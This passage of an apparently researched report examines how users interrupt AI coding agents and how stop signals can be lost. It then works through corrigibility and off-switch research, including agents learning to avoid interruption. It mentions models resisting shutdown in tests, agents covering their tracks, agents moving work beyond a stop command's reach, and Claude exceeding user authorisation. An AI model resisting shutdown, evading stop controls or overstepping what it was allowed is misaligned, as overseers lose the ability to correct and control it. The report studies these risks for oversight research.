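The Claude Code data cover whole sessions, so Anthropic could see how long Claude worked and when people stepped in. The study also uses 998,481 individual tool calls from agents that other companies built on Claude, but Anthropic can't reliably link these calls into sessions. For privacy reasons, its researchers couldn't read the conversations, so Claude classified the data, for example by judging how complex a task was.

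In this study, a turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or until the user interrupts it. This is Bolin's wider sense of the word. The study doesn't formally define an interrupt, but in Claude Code at the time it most likely meant pressing Esc. Ctrl+Enter came later and ends the turn only in some situations, so anyone repeating the study would have to decide how to count it.

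Users who had used Claude Code for about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Full automatic approval also became more common with experience, rising from roughly 20% of sessions among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to step in. The longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January.

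Claude also stops to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so in 16.4% of turns, while people interrupted 7.1%. Anthropic counts Claude's questions as a form of oversight, but warns that some may be unnecessary or come at the wrong moments.

Anthropic lists common reasons for interrupting, based on a sample of 500,000 interruptions. Users did not state these reasons. Claude inferred them from the surrounding session. The last column compares them with the three kinds of intervention:

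| Inferred reason | Share of interrupts | What the user probably wanted |
|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% | Redirect |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | Stop or redirect |
| The user had enough help to go on alone | 7% | Stop |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% | Stop |
| To change the requirements | 5% | Redirect |

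The list covers 68% of the interrupts. More than a third of all interrupts seem to have been redirects, so many people ended a turn to say something they might have sent as a steering message without ending it. They may have had good reason, since a steering message would have let the current action finish.

### From approving to watching

By default, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users who review each step can refuse a bad one before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Anthropic infers that experienced users instead let Claude run, watch what it does and step in when something goes wrong, so they approve fewer individual steps and interrupt more often.

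People have an obvious reason to make this change. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of permission prompts, and over time they stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. The 93% alone doesn't prove inattention, because a careful user would accept just as many if 93% of the proposed actions were fine.

Refusals also complicate the comparison between new and experienced users. If a turn contained five permission prompts and the user had a 7% chance of refusing each one, the user would refuse at least one in about 30% of turns. The real figure would be lower if refusals cluster, as they probably do. New users may therefore step in more often than experienced ones, but by refusing actions before they happen, and the interrupt rate may not include those refusals.

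Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with a model that checks risky actions. In tests, it blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff, but it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic considers this a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip approvals, but arguably worse for those who check each action carefully. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in total, the software stops the model and prompts the user. When the checker misses an action it should have blocked, the user has to notice the problem and know which key stops the agent.

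It is less certain that experienced users are watching. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even they let more than 90% of turns run without stepping in. The data don't show whether a user watched one of those turns and was satisfied or was away from the screen.

Interventions do not always increase with experience. Among Anthropic's staff, they fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Better models could explain the drop in interventions.

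### Other explanations for the rise

Experienced users may interrupt more often because they were a different kind of user from the start. Anthropic's curves include only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and the study came out on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four in five newcomers are casual users who interrupt 4% of turns, and the rest are heavy users who interrupt 9%. Together they interrupt 5%. If only the heavy users stay long enough to count as experienced, the rate rises to 9% although nobody has changed their behavior. Anthropic could test this by following the same people from their tenth session onwards, but the study reports no such comparison.

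Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks. People interrupt complex tasks more often, but the rate on the most complex tasks was only 7.1%, so harder tasks probably explain at most part of the rise. Longer turns could also contribute, because they give people more time to step in. A rate per minute would help separate this effect, but Anthropic gives only the rate per turn.

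Users may also interrupt more because they learn about Esc, even if they don't watch Claude more closely. A beginner who doesn't know about the key might type a correction and wait, or let Claude finish and complain afterwards. In that case, the rate among new users would be low partly because some wanted to stop Claude but didn't know how. Learning could also lower the rate, since a user who finds out that Enter delivers a correction between tool calls needs Esc less often.

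These explanations and Anthropic's could all be true. Anthropic also accepts that some of the change may reflect the product's design, because the default settings steer new users towards approving each action.

### Logs from open-source developers

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent check on Anthropic's data, using almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In Claude Code, these developers interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. That is close to Anthropic's figure for new users.

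Baumann and colleagues found that Claude asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than people interrupted it, whereas Anthropic found the reverse. This may be because the two studies counted questions differently. Baumann and colleagues appear to have counted uses of a particular question tool, while Anthropic's method may also have caught questions that Claude asked in ordinary text.

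After about 46% of prompts, the developers sent an ordinary message correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. That is roughly ten times the interrupt rate, so a study that counts only interrupts misses most of the corrections people make.

Baumann and colleagues describe these objections as coming after the agent's turn had finished. Users may have sent some of them earlier, while the agent was still working. If a user types "Leave photos alone" during a turn and the message waits until the turn ends, a log that records only the delivery time makes it look as if the user objected after the photos were gone.

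Interrupts were disproportionately common just after an agent called the tool for leaving its planning mode. That call was the last one in 14.7% of interrupted turns but accounts for only 0.1% of all tool calls. People evidently read the plan and stepped in before the agent changed any code, when changing course takes the least work. In one case, a user asked for an update to a README file, but the agent began running installation commands. The user interrupted and sent the original request again, word for word, so the log shows a stop even though the user wanted to redirect the agent.

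The sample is unusual because about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool. It also omits sessions in which the user abandoned the agent's work entirely, so it probably undercounts interrupts by people who gave up.

Tests built from such logs can leave out interrupts entirely. *SWE-Together* (2026) turns recorded sessions into tasks with a simulated user who can't interrupt the agent during a turn. The simulated users in *SWE-WhatIf* also reply only after the agent's turn.

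### What an interrupt count leaves out

A log records which control someone used and often the result, but not what the person expected, so it can't reveal mode confusion directly. The table applies this to the five-folder example in Claude Code, with the user stepping in at second 40:

| What the user does | What the user wants | What happens | Interrupts counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses Esc | Stop | The deletions end | 1 |
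| Presses Esc, then sends "Leave photos alone" | Redirect | The deletions end and a new turn begins | 1 |
| Presses Esc with another job in the queue | Stop | The deletions end and the agent starts the other job | 1 |
| Types "stop" and presses Enter | Stop | The agent reads the message at 50 and halts | Probably 0 |
| Does the same while one command deletes everything | Stop | The agent reads the message when all five folders are gone | Probably 0 |
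| Looks for a way to stop the agent and finds none | Stop | All five folders are gone | 0 |

The first three rows look equally successful in the count, although in the third the agent did something the user hadn't expected. The count omits the two worst outcomes. Yue's three orders to her OpenClaw agent probably wouldn't have counted as interrupts either.

Even a change in the interrupt rate is hard to interpret. Suppose people want to stop the agent in 10% of turns and press the right key half the time. The interrupt rate is then 5%. If a clearer interface helps them press the right key 90% of the time, the rate rises to 9%, which is an improvement. But the rate would also rise if more people typed "stop", saw nothing happen and then pressed Esc.

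Differing definitions of a turn make studies even harder to compare. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which also uses Claude Code data, treats any human input as the boundary of a turn, so a steering message would split one turn into two, whereas in Anthropic's study the turn would continue. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) warns that when one Claude Code session starts another, model-written messages can look as if a user typed them. A check of 100 messages from METR's most advanced user found no obvious cases.

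Companies could still look for signs of confusion in their logs. For example, a user might press Esc seconds after sending a message, repeat an instruction within the same turn or type "stop" as ordinary text. Companies could also measure the delay between a user sending a message and the model reading it. Researchers could use this data to find likely cases of confusion, but they would have to ask the users what they had expected.

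### Breakdowns and repairs in ordinary chat

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines how people respond when a conversation with an AI goes wrong. The researchers, all at Stanford, analysed 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from between 25 April and 9 May 2026. Anthropic supplied the data, which exclude Claude Code.

The study found friction, meaning anything that slows a user's progress, in 49.7% of conversations. The user alone caused 19.4% of these cases, usually with a vague request, and the model alone caused 38.6%. In the remaining 42%, the user left something out and the model then misunderstood.

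People rarely accepted this passively. In 78.7% of the conversations with friction, they tried to fix the problem:

- About half of the responses were repairs, such as correcting the model or supplying missing material. Of these, 61.8% led to a productive outcome, such as a clarification or a better answer.
- Another 22.3% restated the request, which more often led nowhere.
- Challenging the model's reasoning worked best, with a productive outcome in 81.5% of cases.

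A language model identified the friction, judged the outcomes and described how users responded. The researchers sorted those descriptions by hand into types such as repairs. They had first tested the model on ten conversations for each labelling task, comparing its judgements with their own. It was initially right only 56% of the time, and they adjusted the instructions until it got all ten right. Its accuracy on other conversations is therefore uncertain, and small differences between percentages mean little.

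The results suggest people are willing to correct an AI, so a low interrupt rate in Claude Code needn't mean users don't care. But their habits from chat may not help them with a working agent. In a chat, users can see from the reply what the model misunderstood and fix it with a more precise correction. If a message to an agent is waiting in a queue, a more precise version joins the queue behind it. Yue twice reworded her order to stop, which would have been reasonable if the agent had read the first version and misunderstood it.

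### Experiments with people supervising agents

People have to notice that something is wrong before they can stop an agent. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this, each with 12 people, using an agent that operates a web browser. In one study, participants supervised three tasks at once and could edit the agent's plan or take over the browser. Of the 31 attempts that finished, 16 were wrong. One participant believed the agent's report that it had added three items to a shopping cart, when the cart held only two.

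The researchers then designed an interface that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, by about two thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. A better display may therefore help people notice some problems sooner while making them less likely to look for the rest.

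Watching the agent can also distract people from the rest of the screen. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examined web pages designed to manipulate their visitors. People avoided the manipulation more often in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised an agent, but they concentrated on the path the agent had chosen and paid less attention to the rest of the page. Thirteen participants said they had to guess why the agent made its choices.

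For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues recorded the interventions of 20 people, who each completed 20 web tasks with an agent they could pause, override and resume. People stepped in to correct mistakes, to add preferences they hadn't mentioned and to help the agent with awkward websites. Some stopped the agent as a precaution, especially when they feared a mistake they couldn't undo.

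The participants fell into four groups. Some rarely stepped in, some did so often, some made brief corrections and handed control back, and some took over late and finished the job themselves. An interrupt can therefore be either a short correction or the end of the agent's involvement, depending on the person. Guo and colleagues also trained models to predict when a person would step in. Agents that used these predictions got usefulness ratings 36.8% higher, perhaps because they consulted people at better moments.

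*Task-State Governance* (2026) comes closest to measuring mode confusion. In its experiment, 37 people used both a conversational interface and one that explicitly manages the state of the task. The study compared participants' confidence with their understanding of the application's state. Participants rated their control over recovering from problems at 5.56 with the explicit interface and 4.63 with the conversational one. But someone who knows which folders an agent has left to delete may still not know whether it will read their message before deleting the next one.

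A search turned up no controlled study that measures whether people know what a key or message will do to a running agent. Researchers could easily adapt Sarter and Woods's simulator method by freezing a coding agent mid-job, showing participants the screen and asking what Enter, Ctrl+Enter and Esc would do at that moment. They could then resume the job, press the key and compare the result with the participant's answer. Asking again while the agent was writing, running tests or deleting files would show whether participants understood the rules or had only learned what usually happens.

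## The off-switch game: what happens when a stop signal is misdelivered

Researchers who study corrigibility formally usually assume that a stop signal arrives, and ask whether the agent has a reason to resist it. Three early papers treat that question mathematically. With a small change, the model in the last one can also show how much worse the outcome is when a stop signal is lost.

### Five conditions for a shutdown button

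*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) requires more of a corrigible agent than shutting down on request. The agent must at least tolerate, and preferably help, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and it must not deceive or manipulate them. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the agent should repair it or at least tell the programmers. It must also preserve their ability to stop it as it creates new systems, so it may build only agents that are corrigible too. By this standard, a coding agent that notices the stop key didn't reach its subagents should tell the user.

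To study the problem, Soares and colleagues reduce it to three steps. The agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. It always chooses what maximises its utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. The programmers have a first attempt at such a function, which may contain mistakes, and want to combine it with an incentive to shut down. The combined function should meet five conditions:

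1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues the programmers' original goal.

The obvious design rewards the agent for its task if nobody presses the button, and gives it a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the reward for the task is 10 and the reward for shutting down is 2. The agent then gains by preventing people from pressing the button. If the reward for shutting down is 20 instead, the agent gains by provoking people into pressing it, perhaps by doing something harmful.

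A technique called utility indifference avoids both by adjusting the reward for shutting down to match what the agent would otherwise have expected to receive. The agent then shuts down when someone presses the button, and it won't give up any reward to make a press more or less likely. But Soares and colleagues prove that it also won't give up any reward to keep its other systems stoppable. If it is writing software for heavy machinery, it will leave out the shutdown command if making the machines obey one takes slightly longer. A stop signal can therefore miss part of the work because of the agent's incentives as well as a programmer's oversight.

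The technique also rewards a kind of self-deception. Suppose the agent earns 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5 on average. An indifferent agent plans as if the button will not be pressed. It can build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent values this plan at 10. Soares and colleagues found no function that met all five conditions.

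*Revisiting the shutdown problem* drops the third condition, because people might want an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. It also ties the conditions to particular circumstances, since the right response to a shutdown request may vary.

### Learning to avoid the person with the button

An agent that learns from rewards can learn to avoid interruptions even if nobody intends it to. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is outside in the rain, a person has to shut it down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Fetching a box therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, which gives the robot more reason to stay indoors even though the person still wants the boxes from outside.

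In another example from the paper, an agent can repeat an action that earns 0.9 each time, or one that earns 1 each time but leads to a state where people can interrupt the agent. Each reward counts half as much as the one before. Without interruptions, repeating the first action is worth 0.9 + 0.45 + … = 1.8 and repeating the second is worth 1 + 0.5 + … = 2. If an interruption takes away the second reward at least half the time, the second option is worth at most 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.75. An agent that takes interruptions into account therefore stays where nobody can interrupt it.

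Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's behavior that should leave no trace in what the agent learns. Whether this works depends on the learning rule. Many agents learn by adjusting their estimate of each action towards

reward + *γ* × estimated value of the next action

where *γ* is the discount on later rewards (one half in the example). In a method called Q-learning, "the next action" means the best one available, whatever the agent really did next. In another called Sarsa, it means the action that followed, even if an operator forced it on the agent. Q-learning therefore arrives at the estimates it would have reached without interruptions, while Sarsa learns to avoid them. One change makes Sarsa safe. After an interruption, the update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

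The proof requires the agent to keep exploring, which it can't do if people stop it every time it reaches a certain place. Orseau and Armstrong therefore include a number *θ* that limits how often pressing the button interrupts the agent. It starts below 1 and rises towards 1 during training. The method therefore relies on a button that is designed to fail sometimes, which is acceptable in a simulation but not when the agent is deleting someone's files.

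Companies train language models partly with policy-gradient methods. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists these methods, along with Sarsa, as not safely interruptible, although a simple modification sometimes fixes this. Pressing Esc doesn't normally change a coding agent's model. But if a company trained a model on recorded sessions and scored every interrupted job as a failure, the model could learn the same lesson as the warehouse robot.

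### Why an uncertain robot leaves its switch alone

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, look for an agent that has a positive reason to keep its switch. Their robot wants whatever is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It is considering an action that is worth *U* to the person, where *U* may be negative, and it has three choices:

| The robot's choice | What happens | Value to the person |
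|---|---|---|
| Act at once | The robot bypasses the switch | *U* |
| Switch itself off | Nothing | 0 |
| Defer | The robot announces the action, and the person allows it or switches the robot off | *U* or 0 |

A rational person allows the action if *U* is positive and switches the robot off if *U* is negative. Deferring therefore gives the person the larger of *U* and 0, written max(*U*, 0). Since the robot doesn't know *U*, it has to average over the possibilities, which the letter E denotes:

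value of deferring = E[max(*U*, 0)]

Whatever *U* turns out to be, max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as *U* and at least as large as 0. The same must hold for the averages:

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ E[*U*]  and  E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ 0

The left-hand inequality compares deferring with acting at once, and the right-hand one compares deferring with switching off. Deferring is never worse than either, and strictly better than both if the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

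Suppose an agent offers to tidy a disk. With probability 0.8 this is worth 10 to the user, and with probability 0.2 it destroys something worth 100. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, and switching off is worth 0. Deferring to the user is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the user allows the good tidying and stops the bad.

### People who press at the wrong time

The obvious objection is that people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child turn it off. A robot that is certain of *U* would defer only to a perfectly rational person because, by its own calculation, any human mistake could only make the outcome worse.

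Their reply is that enough uncertainty in the robot can outweigh a moderate amount of error in the person. They model someone who sometimes chooses wrongly, mostly when little is at stake, and a robot whose belief about *U* is a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². Deferring then beats the robot's next best choice by

Δ = *σ*² × E[*π*′(*U*)] − |*μ*| × Pr(*C*)

Here *π*(*U*) is the probability that the person allows an action worth *U*, and its slope, *π*′, measures how strongly that probability depends on *U*. Pr(*C*) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. A robot has good reason to defer if it is unsure what the action is worth and the person responds to real differences in value. If the switch went off at random, the slope would be zero and the robot would gain nothing by deferring.

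Designers can't simply make the robot as unsure as possible, because it would then be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that a robot with another source of information about *U* might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) objects that a last-resort button shouldn't rely on programmers describing the robot's goals and beliefs without serious errors, since the button is meant for cases where they have made such errors. He would prefer a small, simple module, ideally with formally verified code, that watches for shutdown commands and overrides the rest of the system. The system must have no incentive to remove this module. A harness that ends the turn without input from the model has a similar structure, but its code isn't formally verified.

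Later papers relax the original game's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of human irrationality and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that a robot facing a fallible person will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty may not be enough. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers a robot and a person who know different things. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises that paper's result as showing that private information can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown. It also cites a design by Nayebi that ranks the agent's goals in a strict order and thereby meets formal criteria for corrigibility without any uncertainty about preferences.

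### Adding a stop that gets lost

In the off-switch games above, the person or the robot may be mistaken, but the switch works. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) comes close to modelling a faulty switch, because its human acts rationally only with a fixed probability. The arithmetic is similar for a human error and a software error, but only a software error can be the interface's fault. The following calculation is this report's own.

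Let *e* be the probability that a stop fails and the action goes ahead anyway. If *U* is positive, the person doesn't try to stop the agent, so nothing changes. If *U* is negative, the person presses the switch but still suffers the loss with probability *e*:

value of deferring = E[max(*U*, 0)] − *e* × E[max(−*U*, 0)]

For the disk clean-up, the first term is 8 and the expected loss in the second is 0.2 × 100 = 20, so the value of deferring is 8 − 20*e*. That is 8 with perfect delivery, 2 if three stops in ten fail, and zero if four in ten fail. At higher failure rates, the user would do better not to run the agent. If every stop fails, the value is −12, so the user loses as much as with a robot that bypasses its switch, even though the agent would have obeyed the order had it received it.

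Software can also stop an agent that the user wanted to continue. Codex did this when a late stop request ended the following turn. If *f* is the probability of such a false stop, the user keeps only part of the gain:

value of deferring = (1 − *f*) × E[max(*U*, 0)] − *e* × E[max(−*U*, 0)]

| Stops that fail | No false stops | One false stop in four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 6 |
| 10% | 6 | 4 |
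| 30% | 2 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | −2 |
| All | −12 | −14 |

If some stops fail but none are false, deferring is still at least as good for the user as bypassing the switch, because some harmful actions do get stopped. False stops can make deferring worse than bypassing. Suppose a safer job gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 7, and deferring with a perfect switch is worth 9. If 30% of good runs end in a false stop, deferring is worth only 6.3. An oversensitive stop control can therefore give even a robot that cares only about the user's interests a reason to bypass the switch, which is the motive that corrigibility research tries to remove.

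Mode confusion enters when the user is wrong about *e*. Suppose someone believes that every stop gets through, but half of their stop messages wait in a queue until the damage is done. They run the clean-up because they expect it to be worth 8, but it is worth 8 − 10 = −2. Someone who knew the true rate would leave the agent off or find a more reliable stop key.

#### What silence means

When a message is lost, an agent that works until someone stops it carries on, while an agent that waits for approval doesn't act. If 30% of messages go missing, the clean-up is worth 8 − 0.3 × 20 = 2 with the agent that works until stopped and 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 with the one that waits for approval. When messages can get lost, waiting for approval is better whenever the expected loss is larger than the expected gain, that is, whenever the job isn't worth running unsupervised. This comparison leaves out the time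 that approvals take and the user's tendency to grant them without reading.

#### What the calculation assumes

The user in this model always judges the action correctly, tries to stop every harmful one and makes only one decision. A stop either works completely or fails completely. The model leaves out delay, so it can't represent a stop that comes late but saves three folders out of five.

It also assumes that stops are equally likely to fail whether the loss is large or small. This is probably too optimistic for coding agents, since a single long command can do a lot of damage and also keep messages from reaching the model. Suppose half of the clean-up's harmful cases cause a loss of 20 and half cause a loss of 180, so the average loss is still 100. If stops fail 10% of the time for the small loss and 50% for the large one, the average failure rate is 30%, as before. But the value of deferring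 falls from 2 to 8 − 0.1 × 2 − 0.5 × 18 = −1.2. A company that reports only the average failure rate could therefore make a harmful agent look worth running.

### What developers ask of a model told to stop

Some models have resisted shutdown in tests. *ShutdownMod* (2026) sorts responses to a shutdown request into terminating, deferring, rejecting and ignoring. Developers try to prevent resistance partly by writing down how a model should behave and training it to behave that way.

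Microsoft published a draft of such a document, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, on 14 September 2026. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), a Reuters story, the code would require the company's models never to resist correction or shutdown, to communicate in ways people can understand, and to regard any violation of the code as a failure. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, said the company would collect public comments for six weeks and then use the code to train its models.

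Counting violations as failures addresses the incentive to finish no matter what, because a model that ignores a stop to complete a disk clean-up has still failed. Soares and colleagues doubted that such rules are enough for a very capable agent. If the agent still wants to resist, a penalty for deception gives it a reason to look for ways of misleading people that the rule's definition doesn't cover. They would prefer an agent that never looks for them. How well Microsoft's rule works will therefore depend on how well training can make a model accept being stopped, rather than just avoid what the code forbids.

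OpenAI's prompt for Codex, quoted earlier, makes an exception only for explicit requests to pause or redirect, so it relies on the user's wording, while Microsoft's rule relies on the model's response. A model could follow both rules and still misread an unclear order to stop.

Anthropic wrote a comparable document for Claude, which it calls a constitution, years before Microsoft's draft. BNN Bloomberg contrasts the two companies' positions on whether a model might have moral status. Anthropic is "deeply uncertain", while Microsoft states that its AI is not conscious and rejects the idea that models might have rights. The answer could matter for shutdown, since a model with its own interests might lose something by being shut down.

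### Is a lost stop a corrigibility problem?

On one view, interface faults are ordinary engineering problems and the real problem is the agent's motivation. The best support for this view comes from Soares and colleagues, who point out that programmers can easily make a simple agent shut down at the press of a button. In their account, corrigibility becomes a problem only when an agent is capable enough to think of disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, manipulating its programmers or building agents that have no button.

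By that standard, OpenClaw's short list of stop phrases was a bug, and its developers lengthened the list. A capable agent with a reason to resist might have looked for a way around that repair. Delivering stop messages more reliably also does little against an agent that hides what it is doing. Suleyman described a July 2026 attack by roughly 700 OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a "warning shot". According to BNN Bloomberg, the agents at times tried to cover their tracks.

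The motivation problem is also much further from a solution than the interface faults in earlier sections, most of which have known repairs. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes an unresolved disagreement about what training tends to produce. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that training which rewards deference can make corrigibility stable, because a roughly corrigible agent would help to correct its remaining errors. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined whether training by default produces schemers, which protect their own goals, and leaves the question open.

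The opposing view is that correction depends on how the stop signal is delivered as well as on the agent's motivation. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) treats faulty shutdown procedures as a safety problem in their own right. If a command stops most of the agents in a system, the few still running may become dangerous without the others. For example, a procedure that takes air traffic controllers off the job should take the pilots off too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that an off switch works only if people can identify the danger in time, trace it to parts of the system they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. Any of these conditions can fail even if the agent doesn't want to resist. Even the definition by Soares and colleagues requires an agent to repair or report a broken button.

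A simple product expresses this second view. If a stop reaches the model with probability 1 − *e*, and the model obeys with probability *c*, then

probability that the stop works = (1 − *e*) × *c*

Suppose 30% of stop signals never reach a model, and the model obeys 99% of those that do. Stops then work 69% of the time. Making the model perfectly obedient would raise this only to 70%, while cutting lost signals to 1% would raise it to 98%. If the model obeyed only half of the signals it received, stops would work at most 50% of the time, even with perfect delivery. This second case is plausible for typed messages, since the older models in Munirathinam's server test read an order to stop and carried on. The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured both the delivery rate and the obedience rate for a current product.

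The product treats *e* and *c* as independent, but an agent that wants to continue can make delivery worse, for example by moving its work to a computer that the stop command doesn't reach. The motivation view is right here, because a sufficiently capable agent with bad motives could defeat a stop control that had passed every test. Ordinary faults don't adapt in this way, so motivation matters more relative to them as agents become more capable.

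If an agent doesn't resist being stopped, the larger part of the problem is delivering the stop signal correctly. Misdelivery is an ordinary engineering problem, but that doesn't make it less harmful. Designers of emergency stops plan for hardware failures, which are ordinary engineering problems too. If the harness carries out the stop itself, the model's willingness to stop hardly matters, as long as the agent can't tamper with the harness or move its work beyond the harness's reach. A reliable interrupt is therefore useful under both views.

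Poor delivery also makes bad motives harder to detect. When an agent keeps working after the user tells it to stop, the user can't tell from its behavior whether it refused or never read the message. A developer investigating a case like Yue's needs a record of when each message entered the model's prompt and what the agent did next. Without one, the developer could retrain a model that would have obeyed when the queue was at fault, or dismiss real resistance as a late message.
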